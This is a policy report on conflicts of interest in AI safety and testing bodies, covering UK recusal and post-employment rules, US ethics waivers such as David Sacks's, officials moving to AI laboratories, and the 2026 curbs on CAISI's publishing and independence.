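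Recusal is not enough if any of these conditions applies:

1. The official would regularly have to leave decisions that are the main reason for having the post.
2. The interest affects priorities or informal advice, which nobody can reliably screen.
3. Only the official or an outside employer can tell when the interest is at stake.
4. No independent colleague has both the knowledge and the authority to take over.

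Clifford's conflict over the Anthropic licence met none of these conditions. But his job at Anthropic also affected his role in setting ARIA's priorities and speaking to ministers, and only Anthropic knew which companies it might want to buy. The second and third conditions were therefore met, and the department should have told him in August that he could not keep both jobs beyond a short handover.

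A public body would sometimes lose a good leader under a strict rule of this kind. Clifford resigned a little over a year after ARIA began looking for a successor to Gur, its first chief executive, and continuity matters in a young organisation. The department could have preserved some continuity by agreeing a departure date in August, before Clifford started at Anthropic, and using the weeks before then for the handover.

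## Waivers that let an official keep the interest

Under American law, an official who will not sell an investment, and cannot do the job while staying out of every matter that affects it, needs a waiver of the criminal ban in section 208. British departments have no formal equivalent. They made Ian Hogarth sell his shares in AI companies and froze most of Matt Clifford's.

### The two tests

For an employee, including an SGE in an ordinary advisory job, a waiver depends on the size of the interest. The employee must disclose the interest in full to whoever is responsible for the appointment, who may then decide in writing that it is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Under the regulation on these waivers, which LegalFix reproduces, statements about the employee's good character do not count. The waiver must be signed before the employee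 does the work it covers.

The official deciding whether to grant a waiver may consider the interest's dollar value, its size relative to the employee's other assets, the sensitivity of the matter and how much discretion the employee will have. The regulation does not rank these factors. It also allows a waiver to cover everything in the employee's job without listing the duties.

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official who appoints a special government employee (SGE) to an advisory committee can grant a waiver after reviewing the member's financial disclosure and certifying that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The detailed rule, in LegalFix's *Waivers issued pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(3)*, lets the official consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without the interest.

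Suppose a professor owns $2 million of shares in an AI laboratory, which is half her wealth. She could hardly get a waiver to write AI safety rules as a White House employee, because half of anyone's wealth is a substantial interest. She could still join a committee and keep the shares if few other people understood the subject as well. That is reasonable when a dozen colleagues without shares can challenge her advice. But officials apply the test to each member separately, and it doesn't limit how many members may have waivers.

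### Who signs and what the public sees

The official responsible for the appointment signs the waiver or delegates the decision, so the people who want to hire someone also decide whether to waive that person's conflicts of interest. The agency should consult the Office of Government Ethics beforehand if practicable, and has to send it a copy of the waiver. The office can object but cannot block the waiver.

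Anyone can request a copy of a signed waiver, though the agency may remove confidential details. In practice, access has depended on who was in power. The Office of Government Ethics (2017) released section 208 waivers individually to people who sent in a form. That year, the Trump White House was resisting the office's efforts to release ethics records. It released its waivers a day after the watchdog group POGO asked it to, as POGO reported in *White House Releases Ethics Waivers After Battle with OGE*.

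A chart from the Biden White House (2023) shows that venture capitalists have received waivers before. Andrew Slavitt, an adviser on the Covid response, received one on 20 January 2021. It let him work on the pandemic even though doing so might affect several companies, including the Town Hall Ventures funds.

The chart also includes Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who had an authorisation under the separate impartiality rule to discuss national security with The New York Times although it had paid him $250 for an article. In the United States, Ruth Calder, the hypothetical candidate from Laboratory X, would probably need the same kind of authorisation to work on X's models.

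### The job David Sacks took

The fullest American case is David Sacks, whom President Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks held a policy post and did not run a testing body. He had been chief operating officer of PayPal and had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Because he remained a partner at Craft, Section 208 treated the firm's financial interests as his own.

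The administration seems to have shaped the job so that Sacks could keep his investments. In a letter published by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that the role had shrunk because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or work for the government full-time. Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Working fewer hours did not reduce the overlap between the policies he advised on and the companies his firm owned.

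### The crypto waiver

The first waiver, an 11-page memorandum dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Sacks said he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began.

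Sacks kept stakes in private companies that were harder to sell. BitGo, which stores crypto for clients, made up about 2.5% of his total assets, and the Bitcoin developer Lightning Labs made up 1.1%. All his remaining private crypto investments came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets, and he was still selling three other holdings. The proportion for Craft was 3.7%, according to Goldstein in *Trump’s Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto*. The White House called this "a small fraction" of what he and the firm owned.

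David Warrington, the White House counsel, waived any conflict Sacks had in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever. These matters affect an identifiable group, such as crypto companies, but don't involve a named party. Under this wording, Sacks could advise on rules for the whole industry but could not help decide whether the government should hire BitGo.

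That limit would matter at an AI safety body because an evaluation of one laboratory's model involves a named company. A waiver with the same wording would not let a director who owns shares in that company take part in the evaluation.

### The AI waiver and the 449 investments

The second waiver, which the White House posted online on 13 June 2025, dealt with AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in leading AI developers and large computing companies, including xAI and Meta. He also sold his Amazon holdings. The White House said he had sold, or was selling, over 99% of the holdings that might cause a conflict.

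In late 2025 The New York Times found that Sacks still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. Those stakes made up 63% of the 708 technology investments the newspaper identified.

Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things. The White House started with investments that it thought might conflict with the job, and its 99% figure may refer to their value. The newspaper counted companies that his policies might help "directly or indirectly", which by 2025 could include much of the software industry. Section 208 applies only when the effect is direct and predictable. A start-up that adds a chatbot to its accounting software might gain nothing from a change in chip exports, whereas a company that rents out computing power might gain a lot.

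The question remains open because the filings omit the value of the remaining stakes and the dates of the sales, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. An outsider cannot tell whether the 449 stakes were worth $5 million or $500 million.

The missing dates also matter because a waiver cannot cover earlier work. According to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips. The group also notes that he held investments in the company that makes Nvidia's chips. The AI waiver came out the following month. Unless he had sold any affected holdings before the talks, he would have needed an exemption or some earlier permission. The published evidence does not show that he broke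 the law, but a list of sale dates would have shown whether he still had those holdings during the talks.

### Why a small share can be a large sum

Stating a conflict as a percentage makes it look small when the official is rich. The table applies the 3.8% from the crypto waiver, which was an upper limit, to three hypothetical officials.

| Investment assets | 3.8% of them | Gain if a policy raises the value of that part by a fifth |
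|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $19,000 | $3,800 |
| $10 million | $380,000 | $76,000 |
| $1 billion | $38 million | $7.6 million |

The total value of Sacks's investments is not public, though news reports describe him as a billionaire. If they totaled $1 billion, his BitGo holding alone would have been worth about $25 million.

American rules let an official work on an industry-wide matter without a waiver if they own no more than $25,000 of shares in any one affected listed company and no more than $50,000 in all of them together. The $38 million in the table is 760 times the $50,000 limit.

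A test based mainly on what percentage of an official's wealth an interest makes up lets the richest officials keep the largest interests. There is a case for considering wealth, since a billionaire may care less about $7.6 million than a junior official cares about $3,800, and the regulation allows it. The percentage also can't be relied on to stay small when the stake is in a start-up. If a stake worth 1% of someone's wealth grew a hundredfold, as Anthropic's shares did between 2023 and 2026, and their other assets kept the same value, it would make up about half of their wealth.

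A waiver should therefore give both figures, along with an estimate of how much the official's own decisions could change them.

### The case against Sacks's waivers

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, reviewed the crypto waiver and called the arrangement "graft" (Loizos, *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, 2025). In December she called both documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous and objective analysis (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

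The comparison to a pardon is partly right, since a valid waiver means taking part is no longer a crime. But a waiver is narrower because it depends on full disclosure and covers only the interests and matters it describes. Clark's complaint about breadth also applies partly to the regulation, which allows a waiver to cover a person's whole job.

Warren's objections were more specific. In her May letter she asked the Office of Government Ethics whether it had supported the crypto waiver, when the White House had consulted it, and whether the three unfinished sales were now complete. She also pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure was not public, so nobody outside government could check the percentages. This seems the most damaging criticism, because the waiver's whole argument rested on the size of the interest compared with his total assets.

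Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgement, and that Sacks cared about the technology industry's dominance and ignored public safety. Selling every share would not have addressed Bannon's complaint, because an investor who has spent decades backing technology companies may sincerely believe that regulation does more harm than good.

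### Sacks's defence

Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He called the newspaper's investigation a "nothing burger" and said its anecdotes did not support its headline. The sales removed some of his most obvious conflicts, but they do not show how much he stood to gain from the investments he kept.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The office may well have given favourable advice, but the law gives it no power to approve a waiver, and the crypto waiver left the decision to the "sound discretion of the agency", which was the White House. He also would not have needed a waiver if he had no conflicting interest.

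Several technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, defended Sacks (Fortune, 2025). Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". In March the crypto executive Cameron Winklevoss had said that Sacks would not share in "any of the economic upside", although Sacks still owned part of BitGo. These executives know his work well, but their companies stood to gain from it. OpenAI, for example, had lobbied the federal government for months to override state AI laws, and Sacks helped shape an executive order against those laws.

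### The removal of the ethics office's director

In February 2025, about a month before the crypto waiver, Trump dismissed David Huitema, the Senate-confirmed director of the Office of Government Ethics. Warren's letter called this the first such dismissal. She could not tell whether the White House had consulted the office about Sacks before or after the dismissal.

The timing does not prove that Trump dismissed Huitema because of Sacks, and Huitema could not have vetoed the waiver. But the ethics office's advice is the only outside check on a waiver, and that check is much weaker if the people giving the advice have just seen the President dismiss their director. By May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. Because Greer depended on the President for another senior job, he was badly placed to tell the White House that Sacks should sell his investments.

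### Counting to 130 days

In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many of the 130 days allowed to a special government employee (SGE) he had used, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration.

According to Craft, Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit. The White House said it counted the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser. Either could be true, but he would have had little room to spare, since half of a year's roughly 260 weekdays is 130, or slightly fewer after public holidays. Under the ethics office's guidance, a day counts if the person does more than trivial government work, wherever they are. A long call with the White House from California would count as a day.

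The count matters because SGE status allowed Craft to keep paying Sacks for time he spent on government work. The White House had also noted in the crypto waiver that SGEs serve "on a temporary basis", a justification that weakened the longer he stayed.

Sacks left the role in March 2026. AI Directory attributes his departure to the 130-day limit, but he had held the post for about 14 months, and no count of the days he worked appears to be public. The White House could have avoided the dispute by publishing a monthly total.

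### The President's advisory council

Sacks then moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which he co-chairs. In June 2026 Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he was stepping back from day-to-day involvement in AI policy. He can still formally influence it through the council, which writes recommendations for the President and whose tasks include a report on AI risk. According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

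The government does not appear to have published ethics terms for the current council or any waivers for its members. How much of the general law applies depends on each member's status. People who join an advisory committee to give their own expert judgement normally serve as SGEs, so section 208 applies to them, with waivers available under the easier test based on need. People who join to speak for an industry are not government employees, so section 208 does not apply to them.

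Sacks's status is unclear. He said in March that he was no longer a special government employee. He may have meant only his White House job, or he may sit on the council on some other basis.

If the members are SGEs, a standing exemption usually lets an executive advise on industry-wide questions without a waiver, as long as the advice would not affect their employer differently from its competitors. The exemption covers the interest that comes from the job but not the executive's shares. A member with a large shareholding would need a waiver before working on a recommendation to license frontier AI developers, because only a few companies develop frontier AI. A general report on AI's effects on society might not fall under section 208.

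An official may need a waiver before the first meeting. The Office of Government Ethics (1992) warned agencies that reading papers to prepare for it could already count as taking part.

These rules do little to protect a report on AI risk from conflicts of interest. An official might reasonably certify that the council needs one particular investor, but it is hard to believe that it needs twelve. The European Commission filled its scientific panel without appointing anyone employed by an AI provider. Kanter's FDA research suggests that ties shared by so many members could sway the whole council. The White House should at least publish each member's status, AI investments and waivers with the report. It could also ask scientists without such investments to review the draft.

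### What a defensible waiver would contain

The best reason for a waiver is that the official has started selling the interest but has not finished, as with the three crypto holdings Sacks was still selling in March 2025. Another good reason is that the official cannot legally sell yet. Wanting to keep the interest should not be enough, however small the percentage.

The table outlines a waiver for a hypothetical policy adviser, Daniel Reyes, who cannot withdraw his money from a venture capital fund for another nine months.

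| Item | What the waiver would contain |
|---|---|
| The interest | $4 million in a named fund, including $600,000 in two named AI companies |
| Share of his wealth | The two companies make up 5% of his assets |
| Why he keeps it | The fund's rules prevent him from leaving for nine months |
| What he could gain | About $120,000 if his advice raised the two companies' value by a fifth |
| Work he may do | Advice on national AI strategy and industry-wide standards |
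| Work he may not do | Contracts, grants, tests or enforcement involving either company or a close competitor |
| Profits | He gives up any gain made after his appointment |
| Outside advice | The ethics office's full opinion, with the agency's reasons if it disagrees |
| Expiry | When he leaves the fund, or after nine months, whichever is sooner |
| Publication | On the agency's website before he starts work, with a monthly count of his days if he is an SGE |

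Reyes could still lose money if the two companies did badly, as Moncef Slaoui could on his GSK shares. That risk is tolerable here because the sum is modest and the waiver expires within a year, but it would be much less tolerable with $38 million and no end date.

A White House would most resist publishing the ethics office's opinion. Officials can reasonably argue that advisers speak more frankly in private. But if the opinion stays secret, nobody else can check whether the office approved a waiver or the president overruled it and claimed its approval anyway.

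A waiver like this would not work for the director of a testing body, because it would bar the director from testing the two companies' models and those of their competitors, which is most of the job.

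## Rules for leaving government for industry

An official who owns no shares and needs no waiver may still want to please an AI laboratory, because it could be his next employer. The British government's main safeguard is the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. The rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a company in the hope of a job, former officials from exploiting their contacts or inside information, and companies from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who knows the government's plans or a competitor's secrets.

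### What the official and the laboratory could gain

Suppose a tester on a two-year contract at AISI finds that a model sometimes gives useful help with a cyber-attack. The tester's judgement partly determines how alarming the report sounds, and the people who read it at the laboratory may be interviewing him for a job a year later. He might soften the report to stay on good terms with them, or make it harsher if he thinks laboratories hire people who are good at finding faults.

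The laboratory would gain the official's knowledge as well as his skill. If it learned what a rival's unreleased model could do and when it was due out, it could bring forward its own launch. It could also use knowledge of the rival's weaknesses to win customers. If its own model had the same flaw, it could fix it, which would be good for everyone.

Knowledge of the test methods is the most worrying for the public. A laboratory that knew the institute's questions and how it marks the answers could train its next model to pass. Ministers would then learn very little from the result about whether the model was safe.

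These secrets lose their value at different speeds. Much of what AISI's testers knew about Anthropic's Mythos model became public within days, when the institute released its findings, but a good test can stay in use for years.

### Job talks and waiting periods

American officials negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect it, and senior ones must report the talks within days.

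Under the British rules, officials must approach their human resources department "as early as possible" and must not accept or announce a job before it is approved. But the rules set no deadline for reporting job talks. Restrictions usually begin when the official applies for approval, and by then they may already have an offer. In its published decisions, DSIT routinely barred leavers from commercial discussions that could involve their new employer. It also took two senior AI policy officials off all live policy discussions immediately.

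A testing body should ask its testers for earlier notice, ideally after the first serious conversation about a job. The tester could then move to other work. This would be disruptive, because someone talking to one laboratory should not test its rivals either.

Civil servants at director general level and above need approval for any new job they start within two years of leaving. More junior staff need approval only in certain circumstances, such as when they dealt with the new employer in their last two years in government or saw its competitors' sensitive information. Almost anyone who tests frontier models for AISI would meet one of these conditions if they moved to a leading laboratory. For staff below the senior civil service, the rules normally apply for one year after they leave.

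Only permanent secretaries have an automatic waiting period, which is at least three months. For everyone else, any wait is discretionary and can last up to two years. The guidance that accompanies the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* says officials should not normally join a sector for which they had "regulatory or commercial responsibility". AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether this applies to its testers, although they may know more about the companies than many regulators do.

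The guidance also treats a return to a former career as a reason for leniency. This is reasonable if the concern is that the job is a reward for decisions made in office, since a former OpenAI researcher could probably have got a laboratory job anyway. But a previous career doesn't reduce the risk to rivals' secrets, because the researcher has seen just as much of the rivals' models as a colleague who came from a university.

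The main US law on leaving government, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, sets no waiting period before taking a new job. A CAISI director could start at an AI laboratory the day after leaving, and the law would limit only what the director did there.

### Lobbying and confidentiality

For two years after leaving, the most senior British officials normally may not lobby the government for their new employer. For other officials, the department decides whether to impose a ban and for how long. A former official under a ban may answer a government request for information or accept an invitation to a meeting, but asking for a meeting would count as lobbying.

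American law has three main restrictions, which the Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) summarises for the agency's own staff:

- A permanent ban on contacting the government for someone else about a specific matter, such as a contract, that the official personally and substantially worked on.
- A two-year ban on representing others before federal agencies on matters that were pending under the official's responsibility in his last year.
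- A one-year ban on senior officials asking their former agency for official action on someone else's behalf.

The first restriction would probably cover a testing agreement with one laboratory. A CAISI official who negotiated the agreement could never speak to the government about it on the laboratory's behalf, but could join the laboratory and advise colleagues on what to say.

Section 207 does not cover this kind of behind-the-scenes help, or a former official's knowledge of non-public information. The Federal Trade Commission decided it did not need to fill this gap, noting that lawyers' professional rules generally forbid them from giving such help on matters they worked on in government. Those rules offer little protection to an AI testing body, where most of the people with valuable secrets are engineers, who have no equivalent professional rules. Laws on trade secrets and classified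 information may still apply to them.

Britain's standard confidentiality condition forbids former officials from ever using or disclosing privileged information, though they may use the skills and experience they gained. An engineer who learned a new way to break a model's safeguards at AISI would find it hard to say whether the method was privileged information or a skill. The government would also find a breach much harder to detect than a violation of a waiting period, because the engineer could use the method at a laboratory without telling anyone where it came from.

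### Who applies the British rules, and who escapes them

Until 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised ministers and the most senior officials on jobs after leaving government. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. The Commission publishes its advice once the job is public, and the Prime Minister makes the final decision.

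The Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) concerns a former senior DSIT official who wanted a paid, part-time role at an AI trade body. He had left in November 2024 and still needed advice sixteen months later.

Departments still decide on applications from everyone below that level, which would include most of AISI's testers. The Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments handle these applications in September 2026, and a review of the rules for senior officials in November. Departments publish a summary of each decision about senior civil servants, but not about junior staff. DSIT's lists for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 do not identify anyone as a member of AISI, so outsiders cannot tell from them how many testers have moved to laboratories, or on what terms.

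The change of adviser did not strengthen the rules. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for breaches, including against the new employer. It also wanted a public register of people and companies that had seriously broken the rules. Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* that legal experts thought the rules could be enforced only with criminal penalties.

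The Institute for Government has proposed writing the restrictions into civil servants' employment contracts. This would suit AISI because recruits would know the terms before joining and could not reasonably complain about them later.

The rules appear not to cover direct ministerial appointees. They apply to civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts, and special advisers, with a separate version for ministers. The UK government classes direct appointees as office holders, not civil servants. They owe a duty of confidentiality, but any limit on their next job would have to come from their own terms of appointment. The published terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* ban sharing non-public information but set no condition on later employment.

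This gap is serious because a chair may know more about several laboratories' plans than an engineer who tests one model. If Matt Clifford, another direct appointee, had been a civil servant in the highest grades, he would have needed official advice before joining Anthropic. Ministers could close the gap by adding a clause to the standard appointment letter.

### Officials who have moved to AI companies

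Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, is the clearest example of someone moving from a testing body to a laboratory. She left on 5 February 2025, after a year in which the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She then joined Anthropic, where she is head of beneficial deployments (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*).

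No conditions on Kelly's move appear to be public, which is normal in the United States because former officials generally do not need approval for a new job. If she worked on the Anthropic agreement herself, section 207 probably bars her for life from representing the company to the government on that agreement. Her new job title does not suggest a lobbying role, and there is no evidence that she favoured Anthropic as director. Still, she had led the body that negotiated access to its models, so it would have been useful to state publicly what she would stay out of.

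Several British officials have joined Anthropic under published conditions. Daisy McGregor, DSIT's deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and started in the company's external affairs team 18 days later. She could not engage with the British government for three months, or lobby it for a year on policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. But DSIT let her work on "all aspects" of the government's agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services, signed two weeks before she left. To do that, she would probably have to talk to former colleagues about something valuable to her new employer.

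James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day, with no waiting period or lobbying ban. When Liam Wilkinson, the head of AI incubation, moved to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, DSIT banned him from lobbying for a year (DSIT, 2026). The think tank tries to influence policy, whereas Lowe's new job was technical, which may explain the difference. But for an engineer going to an AI laboratory, a waiting period matters more than a lobbying ban.

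The strictest terms applied to Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff in Downing Street. He applied for an advertised job in external affairs at Anthropic more than eleven months after leaving government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) records one contact with the company while he was in office, a meeting in May 2023 that he attended as a silent observer. The committee nevertheless advised him not to engage with the British government on Anthropic's behalf at all for two years from his last day in office. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would comply.

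Booth-Smith's seniority justified some caution, since he could have contacted almost anyone in government. But the comparison with Lowe suggests that the system controls contacts better than it controls technical knowledge. Sunak, who had set up AISI, also became a paid senior adviser at Anthropic. ACOBA's separate *Advice Letter* of October 2025 covers his appointment.

American laboratories hired more officials in 2026. OpenAI recruited at least three from the Trump administrations and Anthropic at least two, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese-language news report by 财联社. The three named in the report, Chris Liddell, Sihao Huang and Thomas Lind, had all worked in the White House, and none had worked at a testing body.

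| Official | Government post | New job | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | None reported |
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy, DSIT, until February 2025 | External affairs, Anthropic, from March 2025 | Three months without government contact; one-year limit on lobbying |
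| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff, until 2024 | External affairs, Anthropic; advice published June 2025 | No contact with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf, and other limits, for two years after leaving office |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering, until December 2025 | Technical staff, Anthropic, from the next day | Confidentiality; no wait or lobbying ban |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic board, February 2026 | None reported |
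| Sihao Huang | Head of the AI team at the White House science office | Head of frontier compute strategy, Anthropic, September 2026 | None reported |
| Thomas Lind | AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director | National security policy, OpenAI, confirmed around the start of October 2026 | None reported |

Liddell had been out of the White House for about five years, so the one-year and two-year bans would have expired long before. Huang's move deserves more attention because he had coordinated policy on national security and semiconductors, and his new job concerns computing power, which depends on chips. Section 207 would limit some of his contacts with the government, but he could still tell Anthropic how officials were thinking about export controls.

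Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told the news service that laboratories want good relations with an administration that can affect their business through purchasing and export controls. She also said that officials who want to shape AI governance often have more influence inside a laboratory. Officials may therefore move for respectable reasons, and the public may benefit if they make the company more careful, but their inside knowledge is just as valuable to the company.

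### Do officials favour future employers?

Nobody has studied whether AI testers go easier on laboratories they hope to join. Research on two other American agencies points in different directions.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves legal protection. They linked examiners' decisions to the jobs examiners later took, and compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted over 10 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for, especially in years when those firms were hiring. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests the examiners had let weaker applications through.

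deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, they traced the careers of 336 of its lawyers, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such clients had generally been tougher. The exception was lawyers based in Washington, where the researchers found some signs of favouritism.

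The difference probably arises because a lawyer who wins a hard case in public shows employers that he is worth hiring, whereas few people notice when a patent examiner is strict. It is also possible that the best lawyers were both tougher and more likely to get private jobs, in which case the prospect of a job did not make them tough.

AI testing has elements of both jobs. AI laboratories hire people to attack their own models, so a tester who finds a spectacular flaw improves his chances of a job at one. But when he decides whether a borderline answer counts as dangerous, or how strongly to word a warning, his position is closer to the patent examiner's. The patent study seems the better guide to these decisions, especially because the laboratories are nearly always hiring. A safety body could make strictness more rewarding by naming the testers when it publishes their findings, where security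 allows.

### How long a ban should last

The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advised the Prime Minister on ethics, has proposed the toughest rule. According to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2023), it wanted an outright two-year ban on officials taking jobs related to policy or regulation for which they had had significant and direct responsibility. If the government applied this to AISI's testers on two-year contracts, they would be barred from working at the laboratories for as long as they had worked in government, and their technical knowledge would quickly become outdated.

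Pat McFadden, the British minister who announced ACOBA's closure, said the old process was too slow and "puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* reported that ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, wanted the rules to take account of the need for short-term specialists. The Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that legal enforcement could deter talented people.

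The United States has had a similar experience. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission abolished a rule requiring former staff to get clearance before working on certain matters. The agency said the rule had made it harder to hire economists and technologists, who faced no such restriction at other agencies. It was defending its own decision and gave no figures, but its argument is plausible because a specialist with several offers has little reason to choose the one with the most restrictions.

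The length of a ban should depend on how long the official's knowledge stays valuable. Six months would be enough for most testers, because many of the models they had seen would have been released or changed by then. Knowledge of test methods stays valuable longer, so the laboratory should also promise in writing that, for two years, the new employee will not help prepare its models for the institute's tests. Anthropic's written commitment about Booth-Smith shows that a laboratory may accept such terms. Directors and chairs know several companies' plans and have better contacts, so a year's wait is reasonable for them.

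The government should pay people while they wait to join industry. The British rules already allow this if the department cannot find them other suitable work, although it must consult the Cabinet Office. If 20 testers earning the £145,000 maximum for staff below senior leadership left AISI for laboratories in one year, paying them all for six months would cost £1.45 million, or about 2 per cent of the institute's annual budget. Paying them for two years would cost £5.8 million, or nearly 9 per cent, and the laboratories would still have lost interest in some of them.

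## Protecting the body's independence beyond its leader's finances

Share sales, recusals and waiting periods protect a public body from its leader's private interests, but not from a government that orders it to keep its findings quiet or a company that stops supplying it with models. Chris Fall, who directed the American testing body CAISI from April to July 2026, had spent most of his career in government science. ExecutiveGov's summary of his career lists the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and the nonprofit MITRE, but no AI company. Yet while he was director, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

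### CAISI's year

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, as CAISI's director. He lost the post within days, but accounts of how differ. Mitchell, who broke the story on 23 April, wrote that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. Other outlets, including Transformer in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reported that the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign.

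The two accounts may describe the same few days, since a new official often spends the first week on onboarding. Mitchell's article at first said that Burns would leave CAISI, and she later corrected it. The difference between the accounts would still matter legally, because a rule against dismissing a director protects only someone who has already become one.

Fall took over in late April. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.

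On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies other than CAISI some of the most important work on frontier models. According to a letter from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, to two White House officials, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests of what models could do in cyber-attacks, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

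The same report revealed that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyber-attacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use.

CAISI had little influence on the government's biggest AI decision that month. The Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the technology days earlier and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on its capabilities. But the outcome, according to Transformer, depended on a struggle between people the President listened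 to. They included David Sacks, who had by then left his job as AI adviser.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the department's spokesman had told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and said nothing about it being temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in three weeks earlier as head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

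By then the White House was taking over much of CAISI's management. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost the job. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That account relies on two unnamed former officials, and the government does not appear to have published the new arrangement.

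### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI has published some assessments since news of the halt, so the Associated Press's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, a month after that news. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model, followed later in July. NIST has since posted an item on a third, along with draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

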